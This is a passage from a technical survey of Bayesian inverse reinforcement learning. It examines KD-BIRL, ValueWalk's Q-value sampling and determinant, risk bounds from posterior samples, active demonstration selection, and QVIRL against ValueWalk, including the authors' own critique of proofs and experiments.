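Mandyam and colleagues prove that the estimated likelihood converges to the true one as the training set grows and covers the space of reward functions. If the number of expert demonstrations also grows without limit, the posterior concentrates on reward functions that predict the same behaviour as the true one. The theorem gives no convergence rate, so it does not show how much data is enough.

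The theorem also assumes that p(s,a | R) is twice differentiable. For optimal agents, this fails wherever the best policy changes. In the two-state example, the probability of switching in s1 drops from 1 to 0 as R(s1) rises past R(s2). The estimate can still converge on either side, but the theorem as stated does not cover this case. Training agents whose choices change smoothly with the reward would avoid the problem.

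Mandyam and colleagues argue that earlier Bayesian methods lack such guarantees because a function of Q* is not a true likelihood. This objection is fair for the 2007 formula, but not for a likelihood normalized by the sum over actions, which gives ordinary probabilities.

#### The limit on dimensions

On a 2 × 2 grid, draws from KD-BIRL and the original sampler were both closer to the true reward function than draws from AVRIL. On a 4 × 4 grid, KD-BIRL found reward functions with a lower policy loss than the original sampler did after solving the same number of planning problems. Mandyam and colleagues point out that the original sampler had run for too few steps to converge.

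With 25 separate rewards on a 5 × 5 grid, the posterior mean still led to the right behaviour, but some of the rewards were clearly wrong. This is because reward functions are farther apart when there are more rewards. Two random points in a d-dimensional box with sides of length 1 are typically about √(d/6) apart, which is 0.8 for 4 rewards and 2.0 for 25. In 25 dimensions, nearly all training reward functions are about equally far from the proposal, so none is a good guide to its behaviour.

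Adding training data improves the estimate very slowly. For a smooth density in d dimensions, the squared error of a kernel estimate is proportional to m^(−4/(d+4)), where m is the number of independent training points. Halving the error takes 4 times as many points with 4 rewards and about 150 times as many with 25. Records from the same agent share a reward function, so they are not independent, and getting more independent points requires solving more planning problems.

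Features again reduce the dimension. On a 10 × 10 grid, Mandyam and colleagues made the reward a weighted sum of the agent's two coordinates, and KD-BIRL recovered the signs and relative sizes of both weights. They also tested it on a sepsis treatment simulator whose states have 46 measurements. A neural network compressed each state and action into three features, leaving three weights to infer. KD-BIRL had a lower average policy loss than AVRIL for four of five true reward functions, though most of the gaps were smaller than the spread between samples. The true rewards were weighted sums of the same three features that KD-BIRL used, an advantage it would not have with a real clinician's records.

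## 2024: ValueWalk samples Q-values and derives the rewards

ValueWalk, which Bajgar and colleagues published in 2024, needs no planning and keeps the original likelihood. With finitely many states and actions and known transition probabilities, it can sample the original reward posterior. Its chain moves through Q-values, and for each proposed set it computes the one reward function that corresponds to those Q-values.

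### From Q-values to rewards in one step

Planning is hard because the Bellman equation for Q* has unknown Q-values on both sides. If the Q-values are given, the same equation yields the rewards directly:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ_s' T(s,a,s') max_a' Q(s',a')

Any table of numbers can serve as Q. The formula returns a reward function for which that table satisfies the Bellman equation, and since the equation has only one solution, the table must contain the optimal Q-values. Reward functions and Q-functions therefore correspond one to one. With 100 states and four actions, the formula takes about 40,000 multiplications, as many as a single look-ahead in PolicyWalk, and doesn't require solving linear equations.

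The reversal had partial precedents. Singh and colleagues sampled state values in 2012, and AVRIL's penalty uses the reward implied by a Q-function. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) used a smoothed version of the formula to train a Q-function for imitation. Unlike Singh and colleagues, who put their prior on the state values, ValueWalk keeps the prior on the rewards. It also samples many Q-functions, whereas AVRIL and IQ-Learn each learn only one.

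If the reward in the two-state example depends on the action as well as the state, there are four rewards and four Q-values. The chain starts at the optimal Q-values for the rewards (0.4, 0.6) and proposes raising the Q-value of staying in s1 from 5.62 to 5.9.

| State and action | Current Q | Current R | Proposed Q | Proposed R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, stay | 5.62 | 0.4 | 5.9 | 0.59 |
| s1, switch | 5.8 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.4 |
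| s2, stay | 6 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.6 |
| s2, switch | 5.82 | 0.6 | 5.82 | 0.51 |

For instance, staying in s1 now has a reward of 5.9 − 0.9 × 5.9 = 0.59. The best action in s1 has changed from switching to staying, which would have required PolicyWalk to run policy iteration. The reward of switching in s2 has also changed, because that action leads to s1, which is now worth more.

The proposal gives the two actions in s1 different rewards, 0.59 and 0.4. If the reward were known to depend on the state alone, this proposal and almost every other would be impossible. The chain has to sample as many values as there are unknown rewards, so for state-only rewards Bajgar and colleagues sample one value V(s) per state, as in their gridworld experiments.

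This requirement makes the method awkward to use when rewards are built from a few features. If three weights determine the rewards of 100 states, the possible value functions form a three-dimensional surface in a 100-dimensional space, and an ordinary proposal will miss it. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the same group used ValueWalk where every state had its own reward, but used PolicyWalk for a world with only three unknown rewards, one per type of obstacle.

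### The prior and the determinant

The likelihood is simple to compute because the expert model already uses Q-values. The prior needs more care, since it is a density over rewards and the chain needs a density over Q-values. Let P̄ be a matrix with one row and one column for each state-action pair. Its entry for (s,a) and (s',a') is T(s,a,s') if a' is the best action in s', and 0 otherwise. The formula for the reward then becomes R = (I − γP̄)Q, and the prior density of Q is

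p_Q(Q) = p_R(R) det(I − γP̄)

The determinant is the factor by which the formula scales the volume of a small region of Q-space when mapping it to reward space. If the same rewards correspond to a larger range of Q-values, the probability density at each Q-value must be lower.

To evaluate a proposed Q, the algorithm does the following.

1. Find the best action in each state and fill in P̄.
2. Compute R = (I − γP̄)Q.
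3. Multiply the prior density of R by the determinant.
4. Compute the likelihood of the demonstrations from Q.
5. Multiply the results of steps 3 and 4 to get the unnormalised posterior density of Q.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses this density and its gradient to move the chain. Whenever the chain accepts a Q, the program stores the corresponding R as a sample from the reward posterior.

ValueWalk in effect uses the Bellman equation in the prior instead of the likelihood. The likelihood now involves only the Q-values of states in the demonstrations. Its gradient is α(1 − p) for the observed action and −αp for each other action in the state, where p is the probability of the action concerned. The demonstrations also provide evidence about unvisited states, because the values of those states help determine the rewards and the prior makes some rewards more plausible than others.

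Suppose each of the four rewards in the example has an independent standard Gaussian prior, α = 1, and the expert switched once in s1. The proposal multiplies the prior density of the rewards by 0.957 and the likelihood by 0.872, and it reduces the determinant from 0.1 to 0.01. A random-walk chain would therefore accept the proposal with probability 0.957 × 0.872 × 0.1 ≈ 0.083. Without the determinant, the probability would be 0.83.

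The determinant falls because the new policy stays in both states. When all moves are deterministic, the determinant depends only on the loops the optimal policy ends up in, and each loop of length L contributes a factor of 1 − γ^L. Before the proposal there was one loop, staying in s2, which gives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Afterwards there are two, which gives 0.1² = 0.01. Without the determinant, a chain would sample the posterior divided by it, so reward functions whose optimal policy stays in both states would get ten times too much weight compared with those whose optimal policy stays in only one.

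Bajgar and colleagues nevertheless report, without giving figures, that omitting the determinant made no significant difference to the samples they recovered. This may be because the expert in their gridworlds headed for a terminal state. If moves are deterministic and the optimal policy reaches a terminal state from everywhere, there are no loops, and the determinant is 1 whichever route the agent takes. Omitting the determinant would be riskier in a world with many places where the agent could settle.

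Keeping the determinant also takes fairly little computation. Although P̄ has a row for every state-action pair, det(I − γP̄) equals det(I − γT^π), where T^π has only one row per state. For 144 states, computing this smaller determinant takes about a million multiplications. The determinant stays the same until the best action changes in some state, so the program can store it between steps.

### Why the rewards follow the posterior

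Theorem 1 of the ValueWalk paper states that if the chain of Q-values satisfies detailed balance for the posterior over Q, the resulting chain of rewards satisfies it for the reward posterior. The proof converts densities from one space to the other. Writing d for the determinant at Q and d' for the determinant at Q',

p(R | D) = p(Q | D) / d

The probability density of moving to R' is likewise the density of moving to Q', divided by d'. In the ratio of the forward move to the reverse move, this contributes a factor of d/d'. Detailed balance for Q makes the rest of the ratio equal to p(Q' | D) / p(Q | D), so the whole is

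[p(Q' | D) / d'] / [p(Q | D) / d] = p(R' | D) / p(R | D)

which is detailed balance for the rewards. (The printed proof turns two of the determinants upside down, but the slips cancel.) In effect, the reward chain is the Q chain with every position relabelled.

Relabelling does not remove separate peaks. In the earlier example, where the expert's choice shows that x and y differ but not which is better, the determinant is 0.01 for every policy. The density over state values is therefore proportional to the reward posterior at the matching point, with the same two peaks and dip between them. ValueWalk can explore each peak more quickly, but a chain with small steps can still fail to cross the dip.

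### A softmax in place of the maximum

The theorem needs each reward function to correspond to a single Q-function, and it needs the determinant to be the right one. Both conditions hold if the formula uses the maximum, except at exact ties, where the derivative does not exist. But Bajgar and colleagues write that they replaced the maximum with a softmax average, because it can be differentiated everywhere:

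m(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Q(s,a), with π(a | s) proportional to exp(ᾱQ(s,a))

The coefficient ᾱ sets how close the average is to the maximum. It is separate from the expert's α, and the paper does not give its value.

Using the softmax average instead of the maximum has little effect on the rewards themselves. *Finite-Time Error Analysis of Soft Q-Learning* (2024) proves that with k actions the average is at most ln(k)/ᾱ below the maximum. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and ᾱ = 10, the computed reward is therefore too high by at most 0.125. The error is usually much smaller. For example, with the same ᾱ and two actions whose Q-values differ by 1, the average is only 0.00005 below the maximum. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (Song, Parr and Carin, 2018) proves more generally that Q-values computed with the average approach those computed with the maximum exponentially fast as ᾱ rises.

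The determinant is more of a problem. The formula det(I − γP̄) treats π as fixed, but π changes with Q. The actual derivative of the average is

∂m(s)/∂Q(s,a) = π(a | s) [1 + ᾱ(Q(s,a) − m(s))]

and the ValueWalk determinant leaves out the second term in the brackets. It is therefore not exact for the softmax version. The missing term vanishes when all actions in a state are equally good, and fades when one action is clearly best.

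In between, it can change the sign of the determinant. In the two-state problem with γ = 0.9 and ᾱ = 10, if the Q-value of staying exceeds that of switching by 0.24 in both states, the softmax policy stays with probability 0.917. The printed formula then gives a determinant of 0.025. With the full derivative, the weights on the two actions are 1.10 and −0.10, and the determinant is −0.008. The negative sign means that the mapping from Q-values to rewards is no longer one-to-one. Three different sets of Q-values give the same four rewards, so the premise of the theorem also fails.

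Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they believe was the first published example of this ambiguity, also in a problem with two states. They proposed an alternative average based on the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. Its derivative with respect to each Q-value is exactly π(a | s), and it never enlarges the difference between two Q-functions, which guarantees a single solution. A version of ValueWalk that used

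m(s) = (1/ᾱ) log Σ_a exp(ᾱQ(s,a))

would therefore have both an exact determinant and a one-to-one relation between rewards and Q-values. Garg and colleagues use this form with ᾱ = 1, and prove the one-to-one relation. It exceeds the maximum by at most ln(k)/ᾱ, so a large ᾱ would still keep the rewards close to those of the original model.

The flaw probably had little effect on the published gridworld results. The prior there gave each reward a standard deviation of 10, so differences between actions were usually large compared with 1/ᾱ unless ᾱ was very small. A direct comparison with PolicyWalk also showed no sign of a problem.

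### The gridworld comparison

The main test was a 3 × 3 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner, the top right corner is terminal and has a reward of 10, and the cell between them is an obstacle with a reward of −30. Bajgar and colleagues generated 50 demonstration steps and gave each reward an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0. After 100 warm-up steps for each sampler, they drew 1,000 samples from ValueWalk and from PolicyWalk-HMC, which samples rewards with the same gradient method but plans at every step. R-hat was at most 1.01 for every reward. The original PolicyWalk ran for a million samples.

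A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks for any difference between two distributions, found no significant difference between the ValueWalk and PolicyWalk distributions for any of the nine rewards. This is better evidence than the comparison by eye in the 2007 paper because it covers every state. However, the test checks each reward separately, so it would miss an error in how the rewards vary together.

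The rewards of different states were strongly dependent in ValueWalk's posterior. Nearly all of the probability lay where the obstacle's reward was lower than the rewards of the two cells below it, which explains the expert's detour. The terminal state's reward could be positive or mildly negative, but it was negative only when other rewards were too, since an agent may head for the terminal state just to stop receiving negative rewards. The distribution of the obstacle's reward was also strongly skewed. AVRIL's independent Gaussians cannot represent these dependencies or the skew, and its distributions for some states were far narrower than ValueWalk's. AVRIL took 43 seconds to converge on this grid, during which ValueWalk would have produced about 215 effective samples.

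Bajgar and colleagues then measured how the samplers slow down on larger versions of the grid. The table gives the seconds each sampler takes per effective sample, followed by the speedup from one sampler to the next.

| States | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk-HMC | ValueWalk | Gain from HMC | Further gain from sampling values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| 36 | 9.00 | 4.18 | 0.71 | 2.2 | 5.9 |
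| 144 | 246.43 | 18.44 | 0.77 | 13 | 24 |

With 144 states, ValueWalk produced effective samples 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. At these rates, 400 effective samples would take PolicyWalk 27 hours, PolicyWalk-HMC two hours and ValueWalk five minutes.

Slow mixing and planning thus appear to be separate obstacles. With nine states, better proposals hardly helped, because a random walk covers a small space almost as well and planning took most of the time. With 144 states, better proposals made sampling 13 times faster, but the sampler that still planned took 24 times as long as the one that did not. The comparison did not include a sampler that avoids planning by taking PolicyWalk's small random steps through state values. If the two gains simply multiply, such a sampler would need about ten seconds per effective sample with 144 states, so avoiding planning alone would not have been enough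 either.

The factor of 24 may not be due to planning alone. Sampling values also changes the shape of the distribution that the chain has to explore. One of the earlier ridges came from raising one state's reward by 0.9 while lowering the next state's by 1. This lowers the second state's value by 1 and leaves the first state's value unchanged, so in terms of values the likelihood is flat along a single coordinate, which is easier to explore than a diagonal. Other directions may become harder, because rewards that are independent under the prior produce correlated values. The paper reports time per effective sample but not the number of steps, so readers cannot separate the effect of faster steps from that of better mixing. A faster planner in PolicyWalk-HMC would also have reduced the difference.

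ValueWalk's time per effective sample barely changed between 36 and 144 states, although computing the rewards takes up to 16 times as many operations. For matrices this small, the software's fixed overhead probably takes longer than the arithmetic, so the time is unlikely to stay nearly constant on much larger grids. The tests covered only three grids, all of the same design, and the paper gives no spread over repeated runs. In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues themselves wrote that the method still has trouble scaling to problems with many dimensions. They used it as the reference sampler for grids of 64 states.

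### Continuous states

With continuous states, no table can hold all the Q-values. The chain instead samples θ, the weights of a neural network Q_θ that takes a description of the state and returns Q-values. For each proposed θ, the program computes rewards at a chosen set of evaluation points:

R(s,a) = Q_θ(s,a) − γ × average of max_a' Q_θ(s',a') over sampled successors s'

It then multiplies the prior density of these rewards by the likelihood of the demonstrations. Each proposal only requires running the network on the evaluation points and their successors.

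A learner with a model or simulator can sample as many successor states as it needs, but one with only recorded trajectories has to use the single successor that followed each action. The derived reward is then exact if transitions are deterministic, but can be a poor approximation otherwise. Suppose an action has a reward of 0 and leads with equal probability to a state with value 10 or a state with value 0. At γ = 0.9, its Q-value is 4.5. The derived reward is −4.5 if the first state was recorded and 4.5 if the second was. These average to the true reward of 0, but a standard Gaussian prior would treat both as very unlikely, and so would push the sampler away from the correct Q-value. AVRIL has the same weakness.

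The prior applies only at the evaluation points, so the choice of points affects the posterior. When the points come from the expert's trajectories, the prior does not directly constrain the rewards of actions the expert never took or states the expert never reached. Bajgar and colleagues suggest fitting a flexible form of Gaussian process to the sampled rewards to extend them to other states.

The continuous algorithm also has no determinant, because the number of network weights generally differs from the number of evaluation points and the matrix of derivatives is therefore not square. Many settings of the weights also produce the same Q-function. For example, the units in a network with one hidden layer of eight units can be rearranged in 40,320 ways without changing its output. Theorem 1 therefore does not cover this version. Even a fully converged chain samples from a distribution that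 depends partly on how the network is parameterized, so the method is no longer exact in the sense it was for finite problems.

Sampling Q-values instead of rewards is also useful when the transition probabilities are unknown. The sampler can give the probabilities their own prior and draw them together with Q. Each draw changes the decision problem, so a sampler that worked with rewards would have to plan again every time. Bajgar and colleagues give the algorithm that samples Q-values for finite problems but do not test it.

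### CartPole, Acrobot and Lunar Lander

The tests of the continuous version used three simulated control tasks that were also used to evaluate AVRIL. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole on top of it. In Acrobot, it swings up a double pendulum by driving one joint, and in Lunar Lander, it must land a spacecraft safely. The networks were small because every weight adds a dimension to the space the chain samples. The parameter counts below assume that each network takes the state as input and has one output per action.

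| Task | Hidden layers | Parameters | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1 layer of 8 units | 58 | 5,000 |
| Acrobot | 1 layer of 16 units | 163 | 5,000 |
| Lunar Lander | 2 layers of 24 units | 916 | 10,000 |

The prior on rewards was a Gaussian process, under which similar states have similar rewards. Bajgar and colleagues set the scale of similarity by hand, roughly matching how far each feature moves in one step. Like AVRIL, the sampler used only recorded trajectories and had no simulator. They ran it on 1, 3, 7, 10 or 15 expert trajectories, with five different sets of demonstrations. The agent took the action with the highest median Q-value over the posterior samples, and they averaged its score over 300 test episodes.

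ValueWalk and AVRIL both came close to the expert with 15 trajectories, but ValueWalk needed fewer. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that this is because ValueWalk keeps many Q-functions, while AVRIL keeps only one. The predictions on 100 held-out trajectories fit this explanation. As the number of demonstrations grew, ValueWalk gave the expert's actions higher probability and its predictions became more certain. AVRIL's predictions improved consistently only in Lunar Lander, where with little data they had typically given the expert's actions a probability of about 0.00005, even though there are only four possible actions. AVRIL's predictions also tended to become less certain with more data, which suggests that it had overfitted the first few trajectories.

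The comparison does not isolate the benefit of sampling, because ValueWalk also had a different prior on rewards and used the maximum over next actions instead of the expert's own next action. Network size is a less likely explanation, since AVRIL did about as well or worse with networks as small as ValueWalk's. A more direct test would have compared ValueWalk with an otherwise identical version that searched for the single best θ.

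The improvement took far more computation. ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours per run on a GPU (or a CPU for some runs with few trajectories), while AVRIL converged in one to five minutes. Only learning is slow, because choosing an action takes less than a millisecond once the samples exist.

It is also hard to tell whether the longer chains had converged. The paper reports R-hat for the 3 × 3 grid but not for the control tasks. R-hat for individual weights would mean little in those tasks, because hidden units can be swapped without changing the network's output. Checking the predicted Q-values at a few fixed states would have been better. Even the length of the warm-up for Lunar Lander is uncertain, because the main text gives 4,000 steps and the appendix gives 2,000.

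## 2018 to 2026: what posterior samples are used for

A learner that only needs the policy with the highest expected value can use the mean of the sampled reward functions. The mean is not enough to estimate how badly that policy might do, choose the most helpful next demonstration, or test whether a faster method has found the right posterior. These all depend on how the posterior distributes probability over reward functions.

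### Bounding a policy's loss

In the two-state example, the optimal policy for the mean reward is to go to s2 and stay there. Its loss is therefore zero under the mean reward. Under a reward function that makes s1 the better state, its loss is 9 × (R(s1) − R(s2)) from either starting state. Over the 121 grid points, the probability of a nonzero loss is 30 per cent and the average loss is 1.8. The 95 per cent quantile is 10.8, meaning that the loss is at most 10.8 with probability 0.95.

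In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum use this quantile to bound the performance of any policy. Multiplying all rewards by ten would multiply the loss by ten, so they fix the scale by requiring the absolute values of the feature weights to sum to one. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the chain and keep N reward functions.
2. For each one, subtract the policy's value from the value of an optimal policy.
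3. Sort the N losses from smallest to largest.
4. Report the loss at position k, where k is Nq + 1.645√(Nq(1 − q)) − 0.5, rounded up.

Here q is the chosen quantile, such as 0.95, and 1.645 gives 95 per cent confidence that the reported loss is at least as high as the true quantile. In the gridworld tests, each chain ran for 10,000 steps with a step size of 0.01. Brown and Niekum discarded the first 100 steps and kept every 20th after that, leaving 495 reward functions. For q = 0.95, the formula selects the 478th smallest loss. The 471st is the plain estimate of the quantile, but it would be too low about half the time.

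The formula assumes that the 495 losses are independent, but they probably are not, because the chain's steps are so small. On a flat posterior with eight feature weights, even a chain that accepted every proposal would produce the equivalent of only about 100 independent draws. The 478th loss would then exceed the true quantile with a probability of about 75 per cent instead of 95. Someone who knew the effective sample size could use it to choose a higher position in the list.

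A missed peak is a more serious problem. In the earlier example with x and y, suppose the chain stays on the peak where x is better. Going to x is then optimal for every sampled reward function, so the bound is zero at any level of confidence. But half of the posterior probability lies on the other peak, where an agent starting in c loses up to 18 by going to x. The correct 95 per cent quantile is above 12, and running the same chain for longer would not reveal the error until the chain reached the other peak.

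#### How the bound performed

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random 9 × 9 gridworlds with eight features. For policies from an older algorithm for learning from demonstrations, the bound averaged 0.94 after one demonstration, 0.25 after five and 0.13 after nine. It equalled or exceeded the true loss in 98 per cent of cases. This is good evidence that the chains were adequate for eight weights, because a chain that mixed poorly would have produced more failures.

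An earlier theoretical bound gave 143 after one demonstration and 48 after nine. No policy can lose more than 10 in these worlds, so neither value was informative. The earlier bound would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to match the new bound's value after one demonstration.

In a driving simulator, they gave the learner one demonstration of safe driving and had it rank three policies. The bound was 0.85 for a policy that avoids other cars, 1.09 for one that ignores them and 2.44 for one that tries to hit them. A simpler bound, which compares how often each policy and the demonstrator encounter each feature, ranked the safe policy last because that policy kept to the right-hand lane and the demonstrator did not.

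The bound also depends on the expert model. When the demonstrator acted at random 20 per cent of the time, a rationality coefficient of 50 often made the bound too low, while values above 1 and up to 10 worked well. Brown and Niekum also removed repeated state-action pairs from the demonstrations, because frequent pairs could dominate the likelihood. The posterior therefore counts each distinct choice once, regardless of how consistently the expert made it.

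#### Deciding when to stop

*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the same bound to decide when a robot has enough demonstrations. It divides the loss by the gap between an optimal policy and a random one, so a threshold of 0.3 means losing at most 30 per cent of that gap. After every demonstration, the robot reruns the sampler and stops if the bound is below the threshold. In a study with 11 people, the robot needed demonstrations in 22 per cent of the states in a gridworld and 25 per cent of those in a driving task, compared with between 45 and 69 per cent under two simpler stopping rules.

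The paper justifies its use of the samples by citing the "rapid finite-time mixing guarantees" of the 2007 theorem. That guarantee weakens with every demonstration, so it offers little support here. Repeated checking also makes the robot more likely to stop too early. If the true quantile stayed just above the threshold for ten demonstrations, and each rerun had an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting a value below it, the robot would do so about 40 per cent of the time.

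### Choosing the next demonstration

The loss can also guide the choice of demonstrations. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compute the quantile separately for each starting state and ask the expert what to do in the state where the quantile is highest. They then add the answer to the data and sample again. In one set of gridworlds, asking random questions took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as this method to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01.

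This rule, called ActiveVaR, can select the wrong state to ask about. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two states in a row. The two actions earn 2 and −2 in the first state and 10 and −10 in the second, but the learner does not know which action is which in either state. At γ = 0.9, the possible loss is 11 from the first state and 10 from the second, so ActiveVaR selects the first. If the agent is equally likely to start in either state, asking about the first lowers the expected loss from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas asking about the second would lower it to 1.

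#### Expected information gain

The paper's own rules choose the starting state whose demonstration should provide the most information. For a demonstration τ, the expected information gain about the reward is the average of

log p(τ | R) − log p(τ)

over sampled reward functions R and demonstrations simulated from each. The second term uses the average of p(τ | R) over all the samples. With a single reward estimate, the two terms are equal and every question seems worthless.

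Suppose two reward functions are equally likely. In state A, the expert goes left with probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. In state B, the expert goes left with probability 0.5 under both. The learner predicts 50:50 in both states, but the gain is 0.37 in A and zero in B. An earlier rule, action entropy, selects the state where the expert's action is hardest to predict, so it cannot distinguish A from B.

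Sampling error can make a useful question look uninformative in the same way. If all the samples come from the peak where x is better, they all predict that the expert would choose x over y. The estimated gain from asking is then close to zero, although the answer would show whether x or y is better.

The Reward-EIG rule measures the expected information gain about the reward itself. PAC-EIG instead measures the gain about whether the learner's action in each state is optimal, nearly optimal or clearly worse than some alternative. The learner therefore asks no questions about the exact reward of a state it already knows to avoid. A variant gives more weight to states that the learner's policy visits often.

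#### Chains and results

The experiments used three kinds of gridworld, with 16 random instances of each. Each new demonstration meant a fresh chain with 100 warm-up steps.

| World | Unknown rewards | Sampler | Samples after warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6, with three obstacle types | 3 | PolicyWalk | 200 |
| 8 × 8, random | 64 | ValueWalk | 500 |
| 10 × 10, random | 100 | ValueWalk | 1,000 |

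The learner used every other sample. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the work, found ValueWalk unsuitable for the first world, which has fewer unknown rewards than states.

That world contains a "jail" that the agent cannot leave, so all actions there are equally good and the expert picks one at random. With action entropy, every question was about the jail and yielded nothing useful. Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG led to an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 instances. In the 10 × 10 worlds, which had only two possible starting states, the variant of PAC-EIG reached zero loss by the 50th question. Reward-EIG, ActiveVaR and plain PAC-EIG performed about equally well, but clearly worse than the variant. In the 8 × 8 worlds, where the agent could start anywhere, ActiveVaR roughly matched the new rules.

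The paper also proves that PAC-EIG eventually produces a policy that is nearly optimal with high probability. The upper limit on the expected number of questions is about 9 × 10^12 for the settings of the 10 × 10 worlds and a failure probability of 0.1, so the result is mainly useful for showing that learning cannot stall as it does in the jail. The proof assumes that the learner computes the information gain from the true posterior. The paper gives no R-hat or effective sample size for its chains, so the results show that the samples were good enough to choose questions, but not how accurate the samples were.

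Sampling took nearly all the computing time, from about 5 seconds per question in the first world to 5 minutes in the third. At 5 minutes per question, a run of 150 questions takes 12.5 hours on one processor thread. Instead of sampling again after each question, a learner could reweight the old samples by the probability each gives to the new demonstration. This approaches the exact posterior as the number of samples grows, but after a few informative demonstrations, a handful of samples would carry most of the weight.

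The researchers also tried AVRIL, the variational method from 2021, in place of the samplers, but found its uncertainty estimates unreliable for choosing demonstrations.

### Testing approximations against samples

In August 2026, Bajgar and colleagues measured that unreliability and proposed an alternative, Q-based variational inverse reinforcement learning (QVIRL). Like ValueWalk, it derives rewards from Q-values, but it fits one Gaussian distribution to the Q-values instead of sampling them.

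QVIRL uses a neural network to give each state-action pair a mean, a standard deviation and a short list of numbers (an embedding). Pairs with similar embeddings have strongly correlated Q-values, so QVIRL can represent ridges that AVRIL's independent Gaussians cannot. QVIRL then uses the Bellman equation to convert the distribution over Q-values into one over rewards.

The larger of two Gaussian variables is not Gaussian, so QVIRL approximates the maximum in that equation one action at a time. It replaces the larger of the first two action values with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, then does the same with that Gaussian and the next action's value, and so on. For two independent standard Gaussians, the replacement has mean 0.56 and variance 0.68.

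A second approximation gives the probability of the expert's choice when the Q-values are uncertain. If the Q-values of two actions differ by m on average, with variance v, the better one has probability

1 / (1 + exp( −αm / √(1 + 3α²v/π²) ))

With α = 2 and m = 1, this is 0.88 if the difference is certain and 0.70 if its variance is 4.

Training maximises the logarithm of these probabilities minus the divergence of the reward distribution from the prior. Standard variational inference averages the log-likelihood over the Q-values, whereas QVIRL averages the probability of each choice and then takes the logarithm. This penalises uncertainty less, so the result may not be the closest Gaussian to the posterior, and only a comparison with posterior samples can show how close it is.

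#### The test on 64 states

Bajgar and colleagues generated 100 random 8 × 8 gridworlds and, in each, gave the learner five demonstrations of up to five steps. They used ValueWalk as the reference, drawing 5,000 samples per world. They gave AVRIL the transition probabilities, which the original version does not use, and tuned its penalty λ on ten other worlds. The returns in the table are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one 100. Each method's risk-averse policy maximises the average return over the worst tenth of that method's posterior.

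| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Average log density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward distributions | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's predicted policy | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
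| True return, policy for the mean reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |
| True return, risk-averse policy | 75.8 | 66.9 | 36.7 |
| Return in ValueWalk's worst tenth, policy for the mean reward | 59.9 | 49.0 | −86.3 |
| Return in ValueWalk's worst tenth, risk-averse policy | 62.1 | 49.7 | 14.0 |

AVRIL's intervals are far too narrow, and its policy for the mean reward does worse than random behaviour. In a separate test on a 3 × 3 grid, its uncertainty depended strongly on λ. At λ = 0.2, its standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine states, while the posterior samples gave standard deviations of 40 to 64 in those same states. At λ = 0.5, its standard deviation was below 0.001 in eight states, and at λ = 0.1 its distribution returned to the prior.

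Coverage is useful for detecting overconfident methods such as AVRIL, but not for establishing that a method has learned anything. QVIRL's coverage was 0.90, but the true rewards were drawn at random from the prior, so a method that ignored the demonstrations and reported the prior would also cover 90 per cent of them. That method's average log density would be about −2.52, only 0.09 below ValueWalk's. The demonstrations reached at most 25 of the 64 states, and most rewards remained nearly as uncertain as before.

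The distances and returns are better evidence. QVIRL's reward distributions are much closer to ValueWalk's than AVRIL's are, and its policy for the mean reward scores only 4.6 points lower than ValueWalk's. But QVIRL's predictions of the expert's actions are almost as far from ValueWalk's as AVRIL's are.

QVIRL is also weaker in the tails. Its risk-averse policy gained 0.7 points in the worst tenth of cases, well within the margin of error, and lost 17 points of expected return under ValueWalk's posterior. ValueWalk's risk-averse policy gained 2.2 points and lost 4.4. Performance bounds depend on the same tails, so a bound from QVIRL could be wrong even if its 90 per cent intervals are sound.

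For choosing demonstrations, QVIRL was nearly as good as ValueWalk over 30 questions in these worlds, while AVRIL stopped improving after ten.

The reference is also open to question. With a correct model and exact samples, ValueWalk's coverage would average 0.90, but it was 0.888 with a standard error of 0.004. The spread of the chains' samples may have been slightly too narrow. Another possible cause is that the generator made the highest-reward states terminal, which the learner's prior did not take into account.

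#### From gridworlds to Atari

QVIRL can learn from far larger inputs than any exact sampler has handled. For the Atari games *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, its input was four stacked screen images, or 28,224 pixel values, and it learned from 20 demonstrations per game. It scored 19.7 in *Pong* and 701 in *Space Invaders*, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, which learns a single Q-function. Training took about 90 minutes for *Pong* and seven hours for *Space Invaders*.

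No sampler can provide a reference posterior for these games, so the evidence for trusting QVIRL's uncertainty there comes largely from smaller worlds. The 64-state test checks the Gaussian shape and the approximations for the maximum and the likelihood. The main comparison covers only one grid size. Repeating it on increasingly large grids would show whether the errors grow, and ValueWalk has already run on 144 states.

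The Atari version also has sources of error that are absent on the grids. It uses the one observed next state instead of averaging over all possible ones. It compares the rewards with the prior only on small batches of states, and the user has to choose how much weight this comparison gets, whereas Bayes' rule sets that weight on the grids. The width of the Atari posterior therefore depends partly on a user setting, as it does in AVRIL.

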